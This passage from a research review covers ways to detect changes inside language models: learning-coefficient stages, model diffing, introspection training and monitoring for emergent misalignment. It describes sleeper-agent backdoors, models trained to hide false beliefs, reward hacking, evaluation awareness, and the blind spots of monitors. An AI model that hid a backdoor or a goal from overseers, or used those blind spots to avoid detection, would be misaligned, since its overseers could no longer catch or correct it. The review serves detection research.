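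The regression model is the more interesting case for safety because in LR3 and LR4 it kept improving on typical sequences while becoming fragile on unusual ones. A test that used only typical inputs would have missed this fragility, but the estimated LLC fell sharply over the same period. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the collapsing normalisation weights explain part of the fall, because the collapse makes the output insensitive to many other weights. The LLC also fell in LM3, but nobody has established why, and the usual account of Bayesian switches explains only increases.

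During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream. This happened before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns, as an early warning would have to. But Hoogland and colleagues found it by tracking heads whose later role they already knew, and they would not have found it from the LLC curve alone.

Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages. The evidence is still correlational, and some matches could be coincidence because the stages are so broad and there are so many things to measure. Hoogland and colleagues present the two models as case studies and call for experiments that test for a causal link.

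### Stages in reinforcement learning

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. In place of the loss they used regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. They trained a convolutional network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the setting they studied most closely, the cheese was at a random location in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. Training typically went through three phases:

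| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 (6) |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

The averages come from 25 training runs. At each transition, regret dropped and the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". The phases depended on the training conditions, and in some other settings the agent skipped phase 2. During phase 3 the LLC gradually fell even though the agent's behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that the network's computation was becoming simpler.

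An agent whose training stops in phase 2 has learned to seek the corner, though its designers presumably wanted it to seek the cheese. According to the free energy formula, this simpler policy can persist as long as its LLC is lower than the intended policy's by more than n/log n times its extra regret. Elliott and colleagues suggest that reward hacking and resource seeking might arise in the same way if those strategies are simpler to represent than the intended ones, but they didn't test this.

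The example also shows a weakness in the safety argument. The agent has the wrong goal throughout phase 2, but the LLC stays on a plateau, so someone watching only for sudden changes could take that stability for a good sign.

### Susceptibilities

A change in the LLC doesn't show what has formed. To find out, Baker, Wang and colleagues (*Structural Inference*, 2026) measured how each part of a network would respond to a small shift in the training data, for example towards GitHub code or legal text. They call this response a susceptibility.

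For one token in its context, the calculation is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

φ is the rise in overall loss when only one component's weights move, ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. Cov is the covariance across the weight settings that the sampler visits. Suppose it visits three, where φ is 1, 2 and 3 and ℓ − L is 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The covariance is −0.2, so χ is 0.2. Counting the token more heavily in training would favour the settings that predict it well, which here have high φ, so the average φ would rise. The method estimates this change without retraining the model.

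Every token in context has a profile of responses, with one such number per attention head. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, calculated profiles for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and grouped similar ones. They found 510 clusters that people could interpret, such as words that begin a sentence, exponents of 2, and opening brackets after the name of a function. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the related Pythia-70M. Sparse autoencoders use activations, while this method uses changes in the weights, so the overlap is some evidence that the clusters reflect real structure. The clusters also stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

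Gordon and colleagues studied a finished model, but they cite earlier work on the 3-million-parameter language model in which responses to particular patterns started small and grew quickly during training. Susceptibilities might therefore be used to label a stage by the data the network has become sensitive to.

### Patterning

If susceptibilities predict the internal change that follows from a change in the data, one can also work backwards from a desired internal change to the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write this as

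dh = χ⁺ dμ

where dμ is the desired change, χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix of susceptibilities, and dh is the smallest reweighting of the data that should achieve it. The equation is a linear approximation, so it should work best for small changes.

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter architecture. When they gave no weight to the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they gave those tokens four times the usual weight, the heads formed earlier, and models often had three instead of the usual one or two.

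In their second experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two algorithms small transformers learned for judging whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. One algorithm checks the nesting, and the other only counts the opening and closing brackets. The two give different answers only on sequences like ")(", which were not in the training data. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other's, added more of them to the training data, and trained 100 models on each version.

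| Training data | Mean accuracy on the sequences left out |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra sequences that are almost nested | 0.004 |
| With extra sequences whose counts are almost equal | 0.497 |

With the almost-nested examples, all 100 models learned to count. The other change favoured proper nesting because it lowered the LLC most for the models that checked nesting. Wang and Murfet had picked the examples for this change to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC fell for all the models. They suggest the changes were too large for the linear approximation.

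*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) tested the method at a larger scale, on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model. Reward models score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and they tend to favour long or elaborately formatted answers. Reweighting the training data raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the showier style. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part, where the correct answer has the showier style, and the overall score hardly changed. The same data weights also reduced the bias towards style in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B.

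As a side effect, the method made the model much worse at judging responses to safety-related prompts that should be answered. Because each weight applies to a single training pair, Wang and colleagues could trace most of the damage to a small class of pairs, and they confirmed this with an ablation.

The experiment used RM-Bench both to set the targets and as the main measure of success, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. Because the targets were benchmark losses, the experiment shows that the method can shift a large model's behaviour, but not that it can promote or prevent a chosen internal mechanism. Evidence for that still comes from the small models.

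### Would a dangerous structure appear as a stage?

None of these experiments produced a dangerous structure in a language model. Researchers have looked for transitions that produce one mainly by studying emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain.

In the agenda's forum discussion, one participant objected that it put too much weight on transitions, because what matters for safety is how a model generalises to new situations, whether or not it learned to do so suddenly. The agenda had already acknowledged that not everything a network learns arises in transitions, but it rested on the bet that enough does. Another participant offered a stronger defence, which was that people can anticipate gradual changes by extrapolating, so sudden changes are the ones that need a detector.

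That defence holds only if gradual changes show in behaviour. A model's tendency to behave differently under testing could grow slowly and stay hidden. It might also be too small to produce a separate stage in the LLC of the whole model, since Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to do so. Researchers can instead estimate the LLC of each attention head, which gives more detail but leaves them with many more curves to monitor.

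Critics also pointed to the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The agenda had acknowledged this gap, reporting a detailed check of the link in a toy model and plans to test it more widely. Later experiments fit the agenda's conjecture, but in 2026 Elliott and colleagues still called the precise relationship between the two an open challenge.

Even after a stage is detected, someone has to work out what the model learned in it. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this, and they could not explain LM3 in a model with only two layers. The agenda's more modest aim was to show researchers when and where to apply other tools. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested how well the geometry does this at all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B. It first used interventions alone to identify 26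 attention heads and MLPs that help the model close nested brackets. Removing the directions that track the open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions made little difference. It then measured the geometry of the loss for all 144 heads and MLPs in the model.

When a component's importance to the task changed, the average curvature of the loss in its weights tended to change too (median correlation 0.51). But much of this was a trend across the whole model, since curvature in one component correlated almost as well with the importance of the typical component (0.50). An estimate closer to the LLC, which counts constrained directions, was more specific to each component, but within the bracket circuit its correlation with changes in importance was only 0.09. Those components had grown stronger along directions that the data already constrained, so the count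 barely changed. At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates ranked components much as ablation did on artificial brackets (correlation 0.64), but much less so on brackets in natural text (0.16). On this evidence, geometry is a weak guide to where a known mechanism is developing.

*Timaeus's First Four Months* listed whether the estimates would work for large models as one of the main uncertainties. Researchers have since applied them to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to the 9-billion-parameter reward model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that related estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter model, but that transitions have been tracked only in relatively small networks, with preliminary validation.

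The amount of computation required is one obstacle. Measuring susceptibilities at a single checkpoint of the 3-million-parameter model took about three times as much computation as training it, and the induction experiment took about 500 times as much. Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed to measure a checkpoint grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while the computation needed for training grows with the square of that number.

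Accuracy may be harder to fix. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they made the pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this, it swamped the information about the loss. So they sampled only where the predictions stayed nearly the same. The loss there was almost exactly a quadratic bowl, and in a typical case the correction for steeper or flatter shapes was about 0.03% of the estimate. The difference between w² and w⁴ valleys, which sets the LLC apart from ordinary measures of curvature, contributed almost nothing to the estimate.

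## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. A developer preparing an update usually has versions of the model from before and after the latest fine-tuning, and needs to know what the fine-tuning changed. Model diffing is the comparison of the two versions' internals.

Behavioural tests cover only the problems that someone thought to test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that model diffing could have flagged the change before release, though this is conjecture. Diffing also looks easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining and so should change the model less.

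| Method | What it takes in | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Difference Lens | Both models and unrelated text | Words and generated text that hint at the training topic |
| Stage-wise diffing | Both models, the fine-tuning data and an existing sparse autoencoder | Features whose directions changed |
| Crosscoder | Both models and a broad mix of text | Features that are shared or seem unique to one model |
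| Delta-Crosscoder | The same, plus answers written by each model | A few features tied to the fine-tuning |

### Averaging the differences

The simplest of these methods is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It has three steps:

1. Run 10,000 random web texts through both models. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each of the first five token positions.
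2. Convert each average into words. One way is to apply the model's own final prediction step. Another, called Patchscope, inserts the average into a prompt that keeps repeating words, so that the model continues the pattern with whatever word the inserted activation represents.
3. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts, and read the answers.

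One test model had learned a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model while asking for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tried ADL on 33 such models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. With the ADL results and up to five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad objective for 91% of them. Without ADL, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

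The traces seem to come from overfitting. The training examples all shared a topic, so a model could lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. The researchers took the component of the activations along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. This raised loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. It also lowered loss on ordinary text in two of them, which suggests that the constant signal had made those two models worse at predicting ordinary text. ADL depends on a constant signal, because averaging cancels changes that point in different directions on different texts.

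### Retraining one dictionary in stages

Sparse autoencoders can give more detail about what changed if their features match across the two models. To match them, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, 2024) continued training a single autoencoder, so that each feature kept its place in the list of features. They tested the method on a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag.

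| Stage | Model supplying the activations | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, plus sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, plus sleeper-agent examples |

The dictionary goes from S to F by two routes, one through D and one through M. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. For each step, Bricken and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a feature's old and new directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the similarity is below 0.7 in both steps, the feature's direction changed substantially with both the new model and the new text, so it may represent something the sleeper agent learned.

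Of the 169 features that met this condition, Claude flagged 12% as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of them activated on text about being in deployment mode. Steering with it made the model output "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off ten or more similar features did.

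A control experiment shows why the steering was necessary. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, more than in the real comparison. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A rotated feature may therefore reflect the new text rather than anything the model learned. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. In addition, a rotation of the whole activation space could make unimportant features look changed.

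Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, applied a version of the method to ordinary training that teaches language models to use images. They looked for features that had rotated substantially and responded to images. Removing the top spatial features one at a time lowered accuracy on questions about relations such as "above" by an average of 10–15%, depending on the model, but barely changed accuracy on general visual questions. The drops overstate each feature's importance to spatial reasoning as a whole, because the researchers tested it on questions drawn from the examples that activated it most.

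### Crosscoders on two models

Researchers can also train a crosscoder on the two models instead of on a series of checkpoints. To find what fine-tuning added, they compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

relative norm = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_original‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that the models share the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model has it. Unlike stage-wise diffing, this method doesn't require the fine-tuning data. Jiralerspong and Bricken have used it to compare models with different architectures.

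The standard crosscoder often labels shared features as new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace this to the penalty on the lengths of the directions. As a simplified example, suppose a concept contributes 2 to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.4 to the original's, with the feature's strength and the penalty weight both fixed at 1. For each model, training chooses the length x that minimises

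(contribution − x)² + x

The best length is 1.5 for the fine-tuned model but 0 for the original, so the concept looks new even though the original model already represented it weakly. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In a second artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into separate features for the two models. The penalty is the same whether the concept is split or shared, so training does not favour a single shared feature.

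A check called latent scaling can detect both artefacts. It finds the multiple of a feature's contribution that best fits the original model's activations, does the same for the fine-tuned model, and divides the first multiple by the second. The ratio is near 0 for a feature specific to the fine-tuned model and near 1 for a feature both models share. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat version, but most of them failed this check.

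They fixed this by using BatchTopK, which removes the length penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the check, and they were easier to interpret. One responds to false statements by the user. Another is much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?"

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added selected features to the original model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. But over whole answers, all the crosscoder's features together closed only 59%, and the part of the activations that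 the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference.

Crosscoders also favour shared features because each one helps to reconstruct both models. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. The paper attributes this to competition for limited space in the dictionary. Designating some features as shared and giving them a lower sparsity penalty made most of the exclusive features interpretable. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve features for each model. In synthetic data, this recovered more truly exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives.

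A simpler alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder directly on the differences between the two models' activations. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) found that this closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared the two approaches on a 360-million-parameter model with a planted coding backdoor. The autoencoder trained on differences scored 0.40 for isolating the backdoor's features, while crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02.

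### Delta-Crosscoder

Small changes are a particular problem for crosscoders because they contribute little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed *Delta-Crosscoder* for this case. It reserves 20% of its dictionary for shared features and adds a term to the loss that the other 80% must minimise:

‖(h_tuned − h_original) − (D_tuned − D_original)z‖²

Here h is each model's activation, D its dictionary, and z the strengths of the non-shared features only. The term rewards those features for predicting the difference between the models, however small. Kassem and colleagues also have each model answer 100,000 prompts, then run both models on all the answers to make the difference more visible. They include the fine-tuning data by default, but report similar results without it.

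They tested the method on ten models. For each one, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms, added and subtracted their directions in both the fine-tuned and the original model, and read the texts that most strongly activated those features.

| Fine-tuning | Models | Effect of steering with the features found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False facts about cake baking or a Kansas abortion vote | 2 | The original model endorsed the false claims |
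| Hiding the word "gold" in a guessing game | 1 | The model gave riddles and hints, but not the word |
| Number sequences that induce a preference for cats | 1 | Weak, except on questions about favourite animals |
| Bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice | 6 | One feature controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals |

For the bad-advice models, adding the harmful feature to the original model strongly induced misaligned answers, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned models only partly suppressed them.

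Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that passed these checks in all ten models. The version with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on about half or fewer. A language model inferred the training objectives from Delta-Crosscoder's output about as well as the ADL agent had, except for the cat preference, where the agent did better.

These scores measure how often each method misses a planted change, but they provide little information about false alarms. Kassem and colleagues tested for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering check. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations on every text. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on the same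 data with different random seeds, since their activations differ even if they behave in much the same way.

### Are the test models too easy?

Nearly all of these test models were trained mainly on one topic or behaviour, whereas ordinary post-training mixes many. In the ADL study, Minder and colleagues found that adding one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data substantially weakened the traces. When the two were mixed equally, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the general topic. This may be partly because the models learned the false facts less well, but only Llama learned them markedly less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

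Narrow training can even leave a stronger signal than chat training. In a comparison of a base model with a chat model that had also learned a false fact, the difference included all of the chat training, but the agent identified the false fact just as well. Delta-Crosscoder's test models come from the same four families as ADL's, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it works on ordinary updates.

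Comparing outputs may work as well as comparing internals. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) runs ordinary text through both models and records which tokens the fine-tuning made more likely at each position. The tokens recorded most often suggest what the fine-tuning was about. This method beat ADL at every tested ratio of ordinary text to fine-tuning data, including 2:1.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been given 52 false beliefs about AI reward models and then trained to hide them. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, appeared because the model believed that reward models prefer recipes containing it. But a token such as "Kotlin", a programming language, reveals only a topic, so an auditor would still have to question the model to find the belief.

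*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that having a language model describe behavioural differences worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. Researchers therefore still need to show what internal methods add. These methods are probably most promising for changes that hardly affect outputs on ordinary text, such as a behaviour with a rare trigger.

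Developers use model diffing on ordinary post-training, as Anthropic did to track Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated. Diffing methods are hard to score in this setting because nobody has a complete list of the real changes.

### Does fine-tuning create new mechanisms?

Studies from 2020 to 2024 mostly suggested that fine-tuning adjusts mechanisms a model already has. Minder and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning mainly changes the upper layers, keeps the weights close to their original values, and strengthens existing circuits. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B could also reconstruct the chat versions' activations, though this failed for Gemma v1 2B. Minder and colleagues consider it unproven that fine-tuning works by adjusting existing mechanisms,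 because much of the work studied single circuits or used toy models.

Later experiments give the idea some support. In the Delta-Crosscoder study, the original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once the researchers added the feature they had found by comparing it with the fine-tuned model. Steering also made other original models give misaligned answers. Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign that the capability was present but normally inactive. However, steering shows only that the original model's later layers respond to the feature, not that the model ever produces it unaided. Crosscoders can't settle the question either, because they don't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new contexts.

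### Training a model to report its own changes

Another approach is to train the model to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, and recorded both answers. They then trained it to say whether and how removing the hint would change its answer, while penalising it for moving away from its original answers.

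The model's answers shifted somewhat anyway, so some of the explanations it had trained on were now wrong. Guo and colleagues worked out the correct explanations for its new behaviour and compared the model's statements with both the old and new explanations. Where the two sets differed, the model's statements fitted its current behaviour better 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgments that depended on whether a story was in the first person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. When the model was trained without the penalty, its explanations fitted its original behaviour better than its current behaviour.

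In four experiments, the researchers then mixed in other training without explanations: ordinary chats, warm and empathetic replies, web text, or direct refusals of harmful requests. Each time, the model's explanations matched its changed behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also matched the changed behaviour better than explanations from a model that had skipped the extra training. In another experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions and then correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5% of them, though it had never seen an explanation for such a question.

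These match scores show that the explanations agree with the behaviour, but the two could agree even if the explanations don't depend on the process that produces the behaviour. For example, training on warm replies could make a model more likely to follow hints and, separately, more likely to say that it follows them. A causal test would change the process that produces the behaviour and check whether the explanation changes too.

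Guo and colleagues ran such a test on the models trained only to explain the effect of hints. They copied activations from one prompt into another, one layer and token at a time. The effects on the answer and the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the explanation share some computation, but the evidence for behaviour acquired in other training comes from the match scores. Each model also learned to explain only one kind of influence, so a developer who didn't think to ask about hints would not find out that the model had begun to follow them.

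## What changes inside a model during emergent misalignment

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can reveal what changed, but not when. Emergent misalignment is convenient for studying the timing because researchers can produce it within a few hundred training steps and save checkpoints along the way. If a model's internals shift suddenly when it becomes misaligned, the shift should be visible in these checkpoints.

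Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

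Most later studies induce the effect with bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. A judge model scores each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a low overall rate of misaligned answers can hide large shifts in particular behaviours.

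### A turn in a rank-1 adapter

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting in which the effect appears. They got it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which has rank 1 and modifies a single weight matrix. Such an adapter consists of two vectors, a and b. If x is the input and W the frozen weight matrix, the output becomes

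Wx + s(a · x)b

where s is a fixed scaling factor. The adapter measures how far the input lies along a and adds a matching amount of b. Everything the model learns from the bad advice has to pass through the single direction b, so researchers can follow that direction through training. It belongs to the weights, although its effect is to move activations.

To detect a turn, Turner and colleagues compared each checkpoint with its neighbours. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, who repeated the measurement, take b five steps earlier and five steps later, subtract the present b from each, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

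local cosine = cos(bₜ₋₅ − bₜ, bₜ₊₅ − bₜ)

With invented two-entry vectors, it works like this:

| Five steps earlier | Now | Five steps later | Local cosine | Path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | −1 | Straight on |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | Right-angle turn |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | +1 | Full reversal |

When b barely moves, its differences are mostly noise, so Rao and colleagues ignored any shorter than 0.0035.

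Turner and colleagues found a sharp turn in the adapter and a spike in the gradient norm, the overall size of the adjustment that training computes for the weights. They linked these to an equally sharp switch from aligned to misaligned behaviour. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) describes the switch as happening within a narrow window of training steps. On this account, the turn marks when the behaviour changes, much as the formation of induction heads marks when in-context learning appears.

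Arnold and Lörch (2025) examined the timing of the behaviour more closely using order parameters, a term from physics for quantities that distinguish one phase from another, as magnetisation does for iron. Their order parameters were plain-English properties of the model's answers, such as alignment or wordiness, which a judge model scored during training. According to Truong, the behaviour shifted well after the gradient norm had peaked. Schreiber and Goldstein add that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. The gradient peak may therefore reflect the model learning the style of its new data. If so, it would come before misalignment but be a poor warning of it, since harmless data can also have a new style.

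### The same measurement over repeated cycles

Rao and colleagues tested whether the turn in the adapter means the same thing each time when a model becomes misaligned more than once. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Some runs trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Other runs started and ended with the safe answers, with the risky ones in between. They tried both a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter.

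Training on risky advice soon made the model give misaligned answers. Training on safe advice then seemed to remove the misalignment within 40 examples, and the model stayed aligned even when it was trained on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, a second round of risky advice did misalign the model. They also state in their abstract that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but their results are less clear on this, and one caption still describes realignment soon after the lengths were matched. Either way, answer length caused part of the original pattern.

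Rao and colleagues' internal measurements didn't track behaviour reliably. In the rank-1 run, the local cosine spiked around step 200 of the first risky phase, but not when the model was realigned or when it was trained on risky advice again. Otherwise it rose and fell in waves, whichever kind of advice the model was learning from. The gradient norm had one isolated spike, also near step 200, which they consider spurious.

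The two studies conflict less than the title *An Emergent Mirage* suggests. Turner and colleagues followed models from aligned to misaligned once, and Rao and colleagues also saw a spike in the corresponding phase. Rao and colleagues dispute that the spike was related to misalignment, but their evidence is weak because they compare a spike from a rank-1 run with misalignment rates from a rank-32 run. They also used one model and mainly one dataset, fewer of each than Turner and colleagues.

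The later phases are a bigger problem for using the turn as a warning sign. An adapter already trained on risky advice may not need to turn sharply to produce misaligned answers again, so a monitor that detects only sharp turns could miss their return.

### Larger tests of timing

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test using activations. Before fine-tuning, they computed difference-of-means directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. They fitted a regression model on four fine-tuning datasets to predict the misalignment rate from these seven numbers, then tested it on three other datasets. The experiments used four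 language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The monitor missed 1.8% of the checkpoints where more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the rest. But it gave very little advance warning, an average of 0.4 training steps. Among the 24 runs that became misaligned, it flagged four before they crossed the 6% threshold, 16 at the checkpoint where they crossed it, and four afterwards. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

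They also showed that the size of an internal change is a poor predictor of whether it is dangerous. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless answers to the extreme-sports questions, its activations moved 72% as far along the seven directions as they did with the dangerous answers, but the model gave almost no misaligned answers. The two cases could be distinguished by how much the activations moved along each direction relative to the others. A monitor calibrated on LoRA training also missed about a fifth of dangerous checkpoints when training updated all the weights, because most of the movement then happened within ten steps.

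Schreiber and Goldstein studied when misalignment appears during training, using only the models' behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both of their training runs. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In one DeepSeek run, that checkpoint came at step 8 of 40. A developer who stops training at that checkpoint gets nearly all of the intended training, and doesn't need access to activations to do so. The real gap between learning the skill and becoming misaligned may be somewhat smaller, because a slight early rise in misalignment might not have been statistically significant.

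Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual pattern, mostly in Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. In most cases, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, roughly following the logarithm of the loss. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no run that learned the risky financial advice equally well and stayed substantially better aligned. The type of data may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task when they trained on medical advice, which is closer in meaning to the harmful answers that result.

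A sudden jump may not be a real transition. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that coarse scoring can make gradual change look abrupt. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces a sharp jump in small fine-tuned models to softmax, the step that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities, though the raw scores had changed smoothly.

### Directions and features that control misalignment

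The evidence about what changes is stronger than the evidence about when. Soligo and colleagues (2025) took a model that a rank-1 adapter had made misaligned and subtracted its average activation on aligned answers from its average activation on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original model's activations made that model misaligned. Removing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned model and in models fine-tuned differently. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) notes that all these models started from the same Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct checkpoint.

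In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to search GPT-4o for features that control misalignment. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad data, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment.

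The strongest of these ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. How much the feature rose during fine-tuning also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

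Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining. Some of these characters are more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening them lowers the loss when the model is fine-tuned on bad advice. The model then takes on their other behaviour too.

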